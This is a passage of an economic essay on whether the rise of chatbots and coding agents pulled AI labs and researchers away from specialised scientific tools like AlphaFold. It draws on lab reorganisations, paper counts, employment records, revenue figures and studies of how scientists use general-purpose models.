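His second move, to Anthropic, is harder to interpret. The company is a leader in coding agents, but by then it had also been hiring biologists and setting up a laboratory, so he could be going back to science. Neglect of science can't fully explain his departure, because Google was also losing people from Gemini, its main commercial project. Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini and helped to invent the transformer, left for OpenAI in the same week. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) links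 the competition for researchers to a belief among developers that AGI is near.

When Hassabis gave up daily management of DeepMind on 5 August, Kavukcuoglu took charge of Gemini, the research on frontier models and the Gemini app. Hassabis remained chief executive of Isomorphic Labs and told staff he would spend more time there, according to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026). In a memo quoted in 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (2026), he wrote that improving human health should be the leading application of AI. The change gives Hassabis, the person at Google most closely associated with scientific tools, more time to work on them, though he has less control over the lab that made them.

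Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left on the same day to found Discovery Loop with three other senior Google researchers. The company aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Dean told the New York Times that it might make decisions "not necessarily in the company's purist financial interests" (Axios, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, 2026). With more freedom from shareholders, the four chose to build general research systems rather than a series of tools like AlphaFold. This suggests that scientists can prefer general systems for reasons other than sales. The evidence is weak, though, because the founders made their careers in general methods, and their backers include Google and, according to GeekWire, two venture capital firms, which presumably want a return.

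### OpenAI for Science

OpenAI started its science group much later than DeepMind did. In September 2025 Kevin Weil, its former chief product officer, announced OpenAI for Science, which aimed to speed up research with the company's models. In January 2026 the group released Prism, a free online workspace for writing scientific papers with help from a general-purpose model. On 16 April OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model for biology and drug discovery. Weil announced his departure the next day, and OpenAI dissolved the group.

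An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was moving its science work into its model, product and infrastructure teams, according to Quartz. Prism went to the team behind Codex, OpenAI's coding product. OpenAI called this decentralising, according to The Next Web's *Three more senior executives leave OpenAI*, which describes the term as a euphemism for dismantling.

Later events support OpenAI's description to some extent, because scientific work continued after the group ended. In June OpenAI gave GPT-Rosalind the coding and tool-using abilities of its newer GPT-5.5 model. At about the same time it released GeneBench-Pro, a test of how well agents handle messy problems in genomics, according to Huxiu's *AI大厂进军医药，但资本市场等不了十年* (2026). But scientists who work inside a product team lack a separate group's leader to argue for staff and computing power, and they have to compete with whatever the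 team is trying to sell.

OpenAI for Science worked mainly on general models rather than narrow scientific tools like AlphaFold, although the two are often discussed together. Prism used a general-purpose model, and GPT-Rosalind adapted one to a broad range of biological work. Closing the group therefore did not move many people from narrow tools to general models. It also seems unlikely that the group would have existed without ChatGPT, which paid for some of OpenAI's growth and attracted much of the investment behind the rest.

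OpenAI dropped a more specialised project before it had a chatbot to sell. It closed its robotics team in 2020, after the team trained a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube. A co-founder later explained that robots produced too little training data compared with other fields. That decision supports the view that the company preferred general models because they were easier to improve, even before those models made much money.

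### Sora and the turn to business

In the same weeks, OpenAI was closing Sora, its consumer app for generating short videos. The app had briefly topped Apple's download chart. According to The Next Web, it peaked at about a million users, fell below 500,000 and cost roughly $1 million a day to run. OpenAI scheduled the app to close on 26 April 2026.

OpenAI cut Sora and concentrated on coding tools and products for businesses. It might have kept Sora if it had simply been chasing consumers. The Next Web put the business share of revenue at just over 40% that April and expected it to reach half by the end of the year, which would require business revenue to grow by nearly half relative to consumer revenue. The prospect of such growth could draw people from other projects into coding even while ordinary ChatGPT users still brought in more money.

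Sora's closure is limited evidence for this, because the app was losing money and users, and a company with no interest in business customers might also have closed it. Sora cost about $365 million a year to run, or 1.5% of OpenAI's annualised revenue of $25 billion, so closing it saved relatively little money. Freeing up chips was probably more important, and Quartz reports that OpenAI wanted to redirect computing power as well as cut costs.

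Bill Peebles, who ran Sora and left on the same day as Weil, argued that research like his needs protection from a company's main product priorities. He was defending a consumer video project, but his argument applies at least as well to a scientific tool that may take five years and never earn anything. It also suggests that any successful product, whether a chatbot, a coding agent or a search engine, might hurt a company's scientific work. But Google sold advertising for years while it funded DeepMind, so a successful product does not always have this effect.

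### Meta's protein team

Meta's decision came much closer in time to the release of ChatGPT. Its researchers had built ESMFold, which predicts protein structures using a language model trained to fill in missing amino acids in protein sequences, much as the models behind chatbots learn to predict missing words. ESMFold was less accurate than AlphaFold 2 but much faster. In November 2022 Meta published a database of more than 600 million predicted structures, mostly for proteins from microbes.

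In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Meta had laid off the team of about a dozen scientists that spring. The newspaper described the decision as part of a shift from purely scientific projects to AI products that could make money. The timing is consistent with that account, since Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had created a group in February 2023 to build generative AI into the company's products.

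But Meta was also cutting costs across the company. It announced 11,000 job losses on 9 November 2022, three weeks before ChatGPT came out, and another 10,000 in March 2023. Advertising had slowed, and investors were unhappy about Meta's spending on virtual reality. A small team with no revenue would have been at risk in any such cuts. ChatGPT may still have affected which teams Meta chose to keep.

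Meta had no chatbot revenue at the time, since it launched its AI assistant only in September 2023. If chatbots were the cause, Meta was responding to a rival's success and the hope of future profits, which is possible in Acemoglu's model.

Several of Meta's protein researchers, led by Alexander Rives, founded EvolutionaryScale, which raised $142 million in 2024 and built a larger protein model. In November 2025 the company joined Biohub, a research organisation that Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, fund, and Rives became head of science there. Zuckerberg therefore funds, through his charity, the kind of research that Meta had dropped. Meta also kept some scientific work. In May 2025 its chemistry researchers and their partners released a dataset of more than 100 million molecular simulations, which other groups can use to train specialised models.

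ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, may also be reconsidering the role of its science teams. 字母榜's *哈萨比斯过河拆桥* (2026) groups it with DeepMind among the companies doing so, and attributes the change to the growing cost of competing in AI. If that is right, a lab might cut scientific work because frontier models have become so expensive, even if chatbots earn very little.

### Scientific projects that grew

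Isomorphic Labs is the strongest counterexample, because it builds specialised models and has grown quickly since ChatGPT's release. It raised $600 million in March 2025, in a round led by Thrive Capital, also a major investor in OpenAI. According to Huxiu, it raised another $2.1 billion in 2026 and plans to begin its first clinical trials by the end of the year. Hassabis had hoped to start them in 2025. Excitement about chatbots may have helped Isomorphic raise this money, since investors who made large gains on one kind of AI were probably more willing to try another.

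Isomorphic's latest funding round was small compared with what developers of general-purpose models raise. OpenAI raised $122 billion in a single round in 2026, about 58 times as much.

Isomorphic also has to wait for its income. Huxiu gives the example of a deal between two drug companies, AstraZeneca and CSPC, that could be worth $5.33 billion but paid only $110 million, or 2%, upfront. The rest depends on how the drugs do in trials and on the market. Few companies could pay for research on those terms without patient investors or a rich parent company.

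Moving research into a company like this hinders other scientists. When DeepMind and Isomorphic announced AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, with Jumper still heading the protein team (Fortune, 2024), they did not release the code. Many scientists protested because they could not check the results or build on them. Kohli said the lab had to balance access against Isomorphic's commercial plans. DeepMind released the code six months later, but only academic researchers could get the trained model. In this case, research became less open because a scientific tool was commercially valuable, not because of chatbots.

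Anthropic had no AlphaFold of its own and came to science through its general-purpose models. In May 2025 it began offering selected scientific projects free use of them. That October it connected Claude to databases and laboratory software for biologists, and on 30 June 2026 it launched Claude Science, a workbench for researchers. The program can search more than 60 scientific databases, write and run analyses, display protein structures and record how it produced each result. A separate check flags numbers it can't trace and charts that don't match the underlying code.

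Claude Science can also use specialised open models, which makes agents and scientific tools complements in this case. But the makers of open models usually earn nothing when an agent uses them, so Anthropic could increase the use of scientific tools without giving anyone much more reason to build them, unless it funded the development of some itself.

Beyond software, Anthropic has also been building a wet lab, where biologists experiment on cells and chemicals, and it intends to develop medicines. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, its head of life sciences, says the company will focus on diseases that cause a lot of suffering but get too little attention from drug companies. If Anthropic follows through, income from Claude will pay for research that has few paying customers. So far this is mainly a plan, and Anthropic could drop it if money gets tight.

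Researchers have carried skills from chatbots into science as well. Liam Fedus, a vice-president of research at OpenAI who had worked on ChatGPT, left in 2025 to co-found Periodic Labs with Ekin Dogus Cubuk, one of the researchers behind GNoME. The company raised $300 million to combine AI with automated experiments on new materials. A new company in this field probably could not have raised so much in 2021, before investors had seen what a successful AI product could earn.

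### Reading the cases together

ChatGPT cannot have caused Meta's first job cuts or OpenAI's closure of its robotics team, because both happened before its release. It could have contributed to the later changes, but so could the end of the original AlphaFold project, the rising cost of frontier models and the growing ability of general-purpose models to do scientific work.

The reasons people gave are also useful, though most of those people had an interest in the matter. DeepMind and OpenAI would rather talk about a new strategy than about scientists losing out to a product. Someone who has just left, or whose project has just closed, may blame commercial pressure for a decision that had several causes. Kohli's statement that the strategy had changed is somewhat credible because it fits what DeepMind was building, but it gives no reason for the change.

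We cannot observe what DeepMind would have done without competition from ChatGPT. The closest comparisons, DeepMind's treatment of AlphaGo and the founding of Discovery Loop, suggest that some of the change would have happened anyway. Jumper's transfer to Code Strike is the hardest change to imagine without the commercial race, because Google was trying to catch up with two rivals whose coding products were already selling well.

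These cases are also well known because they are striking. The press covers the breakup of a Nobel Prize-winning team, but not a dozen chemists keeping their jobs. Company announcements create the opposite bias, since companies publicise a new product like Claude Science but seldom a layoff, and several months passed before the public learned what Meta had done. Technology companies also reorganise so often that several closures could occur by chance. Suppose ten AI companies each had a science team, and each team had a 10% chance of closing in any year for ordinary reasons. Over four years, we would expect three or four of the ten to close even if chatbots played no part.

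## Where the papers, researchers and money went

Employment records, company accounts and counts of papers are a better guide to the whole field than the decisions of a few famous labs, because they cover far more people. However, none of them measures exactly what researchers work on.

### The range of AI research before ChatGPT

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, studied papers posted by August 2020 on arXiv, a website for papers that have not yet been peer reviewed. About 100,000 of the papers concerned AI. An algorithm identified topics, such as medical scans or online advertising, by grouping words that often occur in the same abstracts. Klinger and colleagues dropped the vague topics, leaving 557.

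They then measured diversity in several ways. Balance depends on how evenly research is spread across topics. The Weitzman measure adds up how different the topics are from each other, however few papers each one has. The Rao-Stirling measure combines the two ideas:

diversity = sum over all pairs of topics of pᵢ × pⱼ × dᵢⱼ

Here pᵢ and pⱼ are the shares of research on topics i and j, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between them, which is large when the two rarely appear in the same paper. Suppose there are only two topics, at a distance of 1. If each has half the research, diversity is 0.5, counting the pair in both orders. If one topic grows to 90% of the research, diversity drops to 0.18. The drop can happen without anyone leaving the smaller topic, so a fall in diversity doesn't prove that any topic lost researchers.

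Balance and Rao-Stirling diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stopped rising in 2017. The Weitzman measure mostly levelled off earlier. AI research had therefore stopped getting broader at least five years before ChatGPT, even though the number of papers was growing fast.

Research involving companies was narrower than other research on every measure, in samples of equal size. Companies worked more on advertising, recommendation systems and faster computer chips, while universities worked more on medical scans, health care and epidemics. So commercial AI research already focused less on health when the main products were search engines and social media.

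It is less clear that being a company makes an organisation's research narrow. Klinger and colleagues compared 188 organisations, allowing for how much each published. Only five of their 18 estimates of the difference between companies and other organisations are statistically significant at the 5% level, though all five show companies as narrower. Stanford, MIT, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were among the narrowest organisations, along with Google and Microsoft. These universities often work with large companies, but they may also be following the methods that work best. The OECD's *Is there a narrowing of AI research?* points out that concentrating on one approach might save effort that would otherwise go into dead ends.

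### Language models since 2022

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted papers at five leading AI conferences. The number with "language model" among their keywords was below 340 a year up to 2022 and reached 3,720 in 2025. Kostikova, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLLMs*, searched the titles and abstracts of papers on arXiv and at language-processing conferences for 90 terms related to language models. The table uses their counts for arXiv's main AI categories and for ACL and EMNLP, two of the largest language-processing conferences.

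| | Share on language models | Number of other papers | Change in other papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five AI conferences, 2022 to 2025 | under 4% to 19% | about 8,400 to 16,080 | +90% |
| arXiv, 2022 to 2024 | 11% to 32% | 46,916 to 57,945 | +24% |
| ACL and EMNLP, 2022 to 2024 | 34% to 79% | 1,590 to 862 | −46% |

The first row probably misses some papers, because the keywords come from titles and authors' keyword lists. The other two rows include too many, since some of the 90 terms, such as "commonsense reasoning", also appear in papers on other subjects. But all three show a large and rapid shift toward language models. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits*, also found topics shifting at conferences across computer science, not only in AI.

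In AI as a whole, language models took a larger share of papers, but the field grew so much that the number of papers on other subjects also kept growing. In language processing, the number of other papers fell by almost half in two years, even though the conferences grew. Some of that fall is a change of method rather than subject, since a translation paper that uses a large language model now counts as a language-model paper. Language models mostly displaced older work on language there, such as earlier translation systems, and protein models were never a large part of these conferences.

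Other topics grew just as suddenly. Papers on diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, rose from about 128 at the five conferences in 2022 to 2,101 in 2025. Companies also sell products built on them, but mostly image generators rather than chatbots. AlphaFold 3 uses a diffusion model too. Researchers evidently move quickly to a method once it starts working, so the speed of the move to language models is weak evidence that chatbot revenue caused it.

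Khanbayov and Kurban also looked for early signs that a topic is about to surge. In their test, 27% of the topics they flagged later surged, compared with 13.5% of all topics. Their list for 2026 to 2028 includes agents, but at that success rate, this is only weak evidence that agents will surge.

### Papers that use AI for science

The number of papers applying AI to science has kept growing, which is some evidence that AI researchers have not been abandoning science. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 63,547 AI-related papers in the natural sciences in 2024 and about 80,150 in 2025, a rise of 26%. AI-related work made up 6.8% of all natural-science papers in 2025, up from less than 1% in 2010. Research that uses AI to study proteins grew by about 71% in a single year, according to Stanford HAI.

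The number of papers at the five AI conferences grew by 38% over the same year, faster than AI papers in the natural sciences but more slowly than the protein research. These figures come from different databases, so we can't tell from them whether science's share of all AI research rose or fell. But they make it very unlikely that the total amount of AI research on science fell.

Chatbots probably didn't cause most of this growth either. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) reports that the use of AI at least quadrupled between 2005 and 2024 in almost every scientific field, and most of that period was before ChatGPT. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025) looks at foundation models, which are large models that other people can use or adapt. By 2024, only about 1.5% of scientific papers used or adapted one. The share was 38% in linguistics and 19% in computer science, but no more than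 4.3% in any other field. So most natural scientists who used AI were probably still using smaller, more specialised methods.

However, counting papers can miss what worries Hassabis. According to Stanford HAI, universities and governments produce most AI models for science, while companies build most general-purpose models. A thousand academic papers that adapt existing protein models may be worth less than one new AlphaFold. The number of papers could keep rising for a long time even if companies stopped starting projects like AlphaFold.

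### Researchers who moved to companies

In a 2023 article in *Science*, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson described how industry came to dominate AI research. About 21% of new AI PhDs in North America took jobs in industry in 2004, and almost 70% did in 2020. Companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. The share of new PhDs going to industry was 70.7% in 2022, according to Stanford figures that the Chinese technology site ifanr reports in *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026). So most new AI PhDs were already going into industry when ChatGPT appeared.

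*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on individual careers. It matches people who published scientific papers with US government employment records to track the jobs and earnings of about 42,000 AI researchers. It can therefore follow researchers who stop publishing after they join a company, whom studies based on papers alone tend to miss.

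| | 2001 | Latest year |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers who work in industry | 48% | 68% (2019) |
| Yearly earnings of the top 1% in industry | $595,000 | $1.94 million (2021) |
| Yearly earnings of the top 1% in universities | $301,000 | $392,000 (2021) |

The earnings, given in 2015 dollars, leave out shares that the researchers have not yet cashed in, so the actual gap is probably wider. The gap began to grow quickly in the early 2010s, around the time a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a large margin. After 2017, the year Google researchers published the transformer, the yearly rate at which researchers under 40 left universities for large, established companies rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while moves to other employers stayed level.

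Akcigit and colleagues then compared researchers who left for industry with similar researchers who moved between universities. Three years later, those in industry were publishing about 65% fewer papers and earning 63% more than the comparison group. They also had over six times as many patents, though from a low starting point. Comparing two groups that both changed jobs is sensible, because people willing to move may differ from people who stay. But researchers who choose industry may already have been planning to publish less.

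None of this shows that research topics changed. Akcigit and colleagues observe a researcher's employer, pay, papers and patents, but not the subject of the work after the move. Someone who left Stanford to work on AlphaFold counts the same as someone who left to improve online advertising. The article by Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson has the same limitation. The employment records also end in 2021, so they can't show how chatbots affected the job market.

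Researchers' moves to companies help explain why publication counts are hard to interpret. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, estimate that moves to top companies reduce the number of papers published each year by about 1,000 in AI and 2,000 in other areas of computer science. Some of that research still happens inside the companies. If most of it concerns general-purpose models, the published record understates how far research has shifted toward such models.

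People from other sciences seem to have joined AI companies more recently. The ifanr article cites a rough count by *The Atlantic* of at least 80 current or former professors at four leading AI companies, and describes the companies hiring mathematicians, physicists and biologists. A physicist who starts improving a language model has changed topic as well as employer. But 80 is a small number, and some of these professors are probably using AI on the same problems as before. Measuring the shift properly would require tracking what the same researchers have worked on since 2022, and no public study seems to do this.

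### Who pays the AI companies

If consumer chatbots are behind the shift, most of the money should come from consumers. In October 2024, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that consumer subscriptions made up about 75% of its business. By April 2026, businesses supplied just over 40% of its revenue, leaving just under 60% for consumers. Advertising was only beginning to contribute, since OpenAI had started testing adverts in ChatGPT that February.

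Anthropic has relied on businesses for much longer. The company and press reports have put businesses' share of its revenue at about 80%. In February 2026 it said that Claude Code, its coding agent, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year, or about 18% of its total revenue. Coding's full share must be higher, because other companies pay to use Claude in their own programming tools. There seem to be no comparable public figures for OpenAI's Codex.

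The table adds the two companies' figures together. Revenue is at an annual rate (recent monthly revenue scaled up to a year), and the calculation assumes consumers supplied 20% of Anthropic's revenue in both periods.

| | End of 2024 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $6 billion | $25 billion |
| Anthropic | $1 billion | $30 billion |
| Consumers' share of the total | 67% | 38% |

On these figures, about two thirds of the growth came from businesses. This estimate is rough, partly because the two companies count sales through cloud providers differently, but businesses would still account for most of the growth if it were moderately wrong.

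Google is harder to assess because its parent company, Alphabet, doesn't publish Gemini's revenue. Alphabet earned more than $400 billion in 2025, nearly three quarters of it from advertising. Its cloud division, which sells Gemini and computing power to businesses, grew by 48% in the last quarter of that year. Google might want a popular chatbot even if it earned nothing, because people who ask ChatGPT a question may not see the adverts next to Google's search results. This pressure from consumers would not show up in chatbot revenue.

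The answer therefore seems to depend on the period. In 2023 and 2024, consumer chatbots were the main source of OpenAI's income and the main threat to Google's, so they are a plausible reason for the labs' rush toward general-purpose models. By 2026 most of the new money came from businesses, many of which were buying agents to write code or do other office work, so consumer demand is a much weaker explanation for the turn to agents.

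### The argument for broad automation

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, writing in 2025 for Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, expected business demand to matter most. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they argued that most of AI's economic value will come from automating ordinary jobs. Hassabis and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, often describe scientific progress as AI's greatest benefit.

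Erdil and Barnett start from the growth of American labour productivity, or output per hour of work, which averaged about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. By official estimates, research by private companies contributed about 0.2 percentage points of this. They add a similar amount for publicly funded research, for a total of about 0.4 points, or roughly a fifth of the growth. About half of the growth came from giving workers more and better equipment, and the rest came from sources such as better management and learning on the job.

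They then compare labour in general with research labour, both of which automation could replace. The United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. By their estimate, a given percentage increase in labour raises output about five times as much as the same percentage increase in research. Even if research caused all the growth that equipment and labour don't explain, its effect on output would be only about half that of labour.

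Erdil and Barnett also think research is hard to automate fully. They reviewed 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that only six needed nothing beyond abstract reasoning. The others involve work such as handling toxic materials or preparing tissue samples. By the time AI can do all of this work, they argue, it will be able to do most other jobs. They conclude that AI companies will make more money from agents that do ordinary office work than from expert assistants for biologists.

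Erdil and Barnett make one point that partly supports Hassabis. They argue that companies will put less effort into AI for science than would be best for society, because most of the value of research goes to people other than the company that pays for it. But they claim that ordinary automation is worth more even when these wider benefits are included.

A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, accepts much of their analysis but predicts that AI research will be automated early, because AI researchers are expensive, regulators place few restrictions on their work, and a model that makes many mistakes can still be useful if it sometimes has a very good idea. AI companies also know this job better than any other. Governments may care more about research on chips and weapons than about overall growth. Since coding is a large part of both AI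 research and ordinary office work, the recent success of coding agents is consistent with either side's prediction.

A commenter on the reply argues that if AI cured cancer, the benefit to humanity would be much larger than the effect on economic output. This is a strong objection to using productivity figures to decide what AI is best used for, but a much weaker one to the forecast about companies, because a lab can't charge for most of the value of a longer life. If the objection and the forecast are both right, the market will favour office agents even where scientific tools would do more good.

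### Chinese facial-recognition companies

Revenue figures show who pays for AI, but not whether a new customer changes what a company develops. The closest thing to a natural experiment on this within AI is *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022), a study of Chinese companies that make facial-recognition software and sell it to the police. A police contract can give a company access to huge amounts of street-camera video, which it can use to train its models.

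Beraja and colleagues identified 7,837 facial-recognition companies, of which 1,095 had won at least one government contract. They called a police contract data-rich if the area had more surveillance cameras per person than was typical, and data-scarce if it had fewer. They counted the software each company registered before and after its first contract, and used a language-processing model to separate products for commercial customers from those for government.

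Over three years, companies with data-rich contracts went on to release about two more commercial products than companies with data-scarce contracts. The two groups had followed similar trends before the contracts. Products for government increased as well, so government work did not crowd out commercial work overall. The companies also developed more software for storing and transmitting data.

Both groups had won police contracts, so the comparison measures the effect of the data that came with some of the contracts, not the effect of having the police as a customer. The government did not award contracts at random, and the areas with many cameras may have differed in other ways, but Beraja and colleagues found no sign that money, reputation or political connections explained the result. The model that sorted products by customer was right about 72% of the time, and the counts are a weak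 measure of quality because a minor product counts as much as an important one.

For AI labs, the study suggests that serving one group of customers can make it easier to build products for others, as long as the same data is useful for both. Police cameras and shop cameras, for example, both record faces. Chatbot conversations can help a company build a better coding or office agent, but they contain almost nothing that would help a model predict a protein's shape. Chatbots may therefore strengthen a lab's later work on general-purpose agents without strengthening its scientific tools, even if nobody moves between teams.

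This kind of advantage can also lead companies to innovate in ways that are bad for society. In an earlier version of the study, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2021) used a model of directed technical change to show that a surveillance state's demand for AI might increase economic growth while distorting innovation and harming civil liberties.

### Money for AI in science

Investors have put far more money into general-purpose labs than into companies that focus on science. OpenAI raised $122 billion in a 2026 round and Anthropic raised $30 billion in a February 2026 round, for a total of $152 billion. Five of the best-funded AI companies in science (Isomorphic Labs, Xaira, Lila Sciences, Periodic Labs and EvolutionaryScale) have announced rounds totaling about $4.7 billion since the start of 2024. The two general-purpose labs raised about 32 times as much in one round each.

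The ratio exaggerates the difference in research spending. Much of what OpenAI and Anthropic raise pays for chips used to answer customers' questions. Drug companies also spend their own money on AI, and Google funds DeepMind's scientific work internally, so neither appears in the $4.7 billion. But some of the $4.7 billion is not for narrow scientific tools, since Lila and Periodic want to build broad systems that can plan and run experiments.

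Investors were already interested in AI for science before ChatGPT. Insitro, which uses machine learning to look for drugs, raised $400 million in one round in 2021. Isomorphic's $2.1 billion round was about five times as large, but a few large deals can't show how much total funding for AI in science grew, or how much it would have grown without chatbots. These deals are consistent with science receiving more money than before but a much smaller share of AI investment.

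Governments have begun to add their own money. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to start the Genesis Mission, which will use government scientific data and the national laboratories' supercomputers to train scientific models and build agents that test hypotheses and automate research. In December the department announced more than $320 million for related projects, and 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to take part. The programme therefore supports both scientific tools and general-purpose agents, and gives chatbot companies a new reason to work on science.

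Britain published its AI for Science Strategy, also in November 2025. It commits up to £137 million to data, computing power and training, and its first priority is drug discovery. Private investors spend far more than either government. OpenAI's 2026 funding round alone was about 380 times the amount in the American announcement.

But these programmes are only a small part of what governments contribute to scientific tools. By a common estimate, working out one protein structure by experiment costs roughly $100,000, so the 150,000 structures that DeepMind used to train AlphaFold would cost about $15 billion to reproduce. Public funders paid for most of them, usually without AI in mind. Britain is now funding data collection specifically to train AI. It has put up to £8 million into OpenBind, a project that aims to collect 20 times as much data on how drugs attach to proteins as scientists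 have gathered in the past 50 years. If the project succeeds, any lab will have the data to train a tool for this problem, whether or not the lab sells a chatbot.

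## Whether general models replace specialised scientific tools

Suppose a lab stopped work on a protein model in 2023 and moved the team to a chatbot. If a later version of the chatbot can do what the protein model would have done, the move only delayed that work. If it can't, but it helps biologists get more out of existing protein models, that help offsets some of the loss. The harm to Hassabis's kind of science is largest if general-purpose models neither do the work nor help with it.

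### How scientists divide the work

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed picture of which tools scientists use for which tasks. The team came mostly from Google and Google DeepMind, with partners at MIT's FutureTech research group. They sampled about 15 million anonymous interactions with Gemini, catalogued 2,690 specialised models, and surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. They sorted all three sets of data by the same list of scientific tasks.

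About 360,000 of the Gemini conversations seemed to concern actual research, according to DeepTech深科技's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026). Data analysis and modelling made up about 42% of them, and writing up results came second. The specialised models in the inventory do tasks such as predicting protein structures, reading genomes, searching for materials, interpreting medical scans and forecasting the weather. They cover 83% of the subfields in OpenAlex, a large catalogue of academic papers. The surveyed scientists used specialised models about as much as they used coding assistants.

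Specialised models were therefore still in wide use almost four years after ChatGPT came out. But the inventory counts existing models, many of them old, so it doesn't show whether labs have been starting fewer new ones.

Codreanu and colleagues conclude that general and specialised models complement each other. Both do "data analysis", but most of this overlap disappeared when the team divided the work into finer tasks. A biologist might use Gemini to search the literature, write a script and run a statistical test, then use AlphaFold to predict a protein's structure and a third model to simulate how the protein moves.

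### Why low overlap does not settle the matter

The amount of overlap depends on how finely one divides the tasks. A car and a train both take people to work, but they don't overlap if "driving to work" and "taking the train to work" count as separate tasks. They are still substitutes, because some drivers would switch if train fares fell. Other products with no overlap are unrelated, such as a microscope and a payroll program.

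In Acemoglu's model, the effect of a chatbot boom depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how much people change their relative use of two goods when relative prices change. If the price of general-purpose models halved and scientists then used them 1.4 times as much relative to specialised models, σ would be about 0.5 and the two would be complements. If relative use rose 3.2 times, σ would be about 1.7 and they would be substitutes. The low overlap that Codreanu and colleagues found is compatible with either result, because they looked at who does what now, not at how people respond to a change.

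A giveaway by OpenAI may make it possible to test whether general models replace specialised tools or complement them. In November 2026 it planned to give free subscriptions to the first 50,000 eligible researchers who applied, plus two collaborators each, according to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？OpenAI新报告揭秘* (2026). An economist could compare researchers who applied just before the places ran out with those who applied just after. If the first group then ran AlphaFold more often, that would be much better evidence that the two are complements than a list of tasks is. The result would apply only to the models of 2026, since a later model might do tasks that today's can't.

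Google's behaviour also hints that specialised models will remain useful. In June 2026 it announced that it would sell models from SandboxAQ, a company that Alphabet spun out in 2022, through its cloud service. SandboxAQ trains them on numerical data and scientific equations instead of text. *Google Cloud will sell specialist AI models built for science* (Constantin, 2026) explains that customers can use Gemini for reasoning and as the interface, and SandboxAQ's models for the chemistry or physics. Google would have less reason to do this if it expected Gemini to make such models obsolete within a year or two. However, listing another company's product costs Google very little, so I think this is only weak evidence of what it expects.

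### What scientists ask ChatGPT to do

OpenAI's own study covers a smaller but better-defined group. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than 580,000 research messages from 1,819 academic scientists to whom OpenAI had given free access. The team used software to sort the messages by activity, without reading them, and also surveyed 251 of the scientists.

| | Google and MIT | OpenAI |
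|---|---|---|
| Material about research | about 360,000 conversations | more than 580,000 messages |
| Largest use | data analysis and modelling, 42% | reading and learning, 28% |
| Second-largest use | writing and communicating results | writing and communicating, 27% |
| Scientists surveyed | 637 | 251 |
| Their estimate of the benefit | 6.9 hours saved a week | the same work would take 1.9 times as long without AI |

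The two studies count use differently, which may be why they seem to disagree about the main one. Liao and colleagues averaged over scientists, so each person has equal weight, while the Google figure is a share of all conversations. Suppose one scientist has 10 conversations, all about reading, and another has 90, all about data. Reading's share averages 50% across the two scientists but is only 10% of all conversations. Google's sample also includes use through its programming interface, which probably suits data analysis better than reading.

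Neither result suggests that chatbots are replacing protein models. A scientist who uses ChatGPT to summarise a paper would not otherwise have used AlphaFold for that. But Liao and colleagues studied only OpenAI's products, so their study doesn't show which other tools these scientists used or gave up.

Both companies studied products they sell. The OpenAI study's three authors all work for the company, and two also hold university posts. Google makes both Gemini and AlphaFold, so it benefits from a finding that scientists need both. The samples probably lean toward enthusiasts. The scientists OpenAI studied had applied for ChatGPT, and Google recruited its survey respondents through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI, according to Hall in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

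The time savings are the least reliable figures, because they are the scientists' own estimates. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026) reports that Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville doubts them on the grounds that people judge their own productivity badly and AI enthusiasts are worse at it. A 2025 trial by the research group METR offers some support. Experienced programmers in the trial thought AI tools had made them 20% faster, when the tools had made them 19% slower. Although the tools have improved a great deal since then, people are probably no better at judging their own speed.

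According to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), Anthropic analysed 207,049 research sessions with its own product, Claude, and found that scientists use it most where it already performs well, rather than on the problems they call hardest. A large number of research conversations is therefore weak evidence of progress on the problems for which Hassabis wanted more AlphaFolds.

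### The slow part of science

Saving time at a computer helps less if most of the delay is in the laboratory. Suppose a biologist's project takes 100 hours, half in the laboratory and half at a computer, and AI makes the computer work 1.9 times as fast. The project now takes about 76 hours, so she can finish about 1.3 times as many projects in the same time. Even if AI did the computer work instantly, she could only double her output.

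About 44% of the scientists in the Google survey said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research over the past two years, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Experiments and data collection were the most common bottleneck, named by 24% of all respondents and 30% of those in the physical sciences and engineering. Codreanu told Hall that 46% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output.

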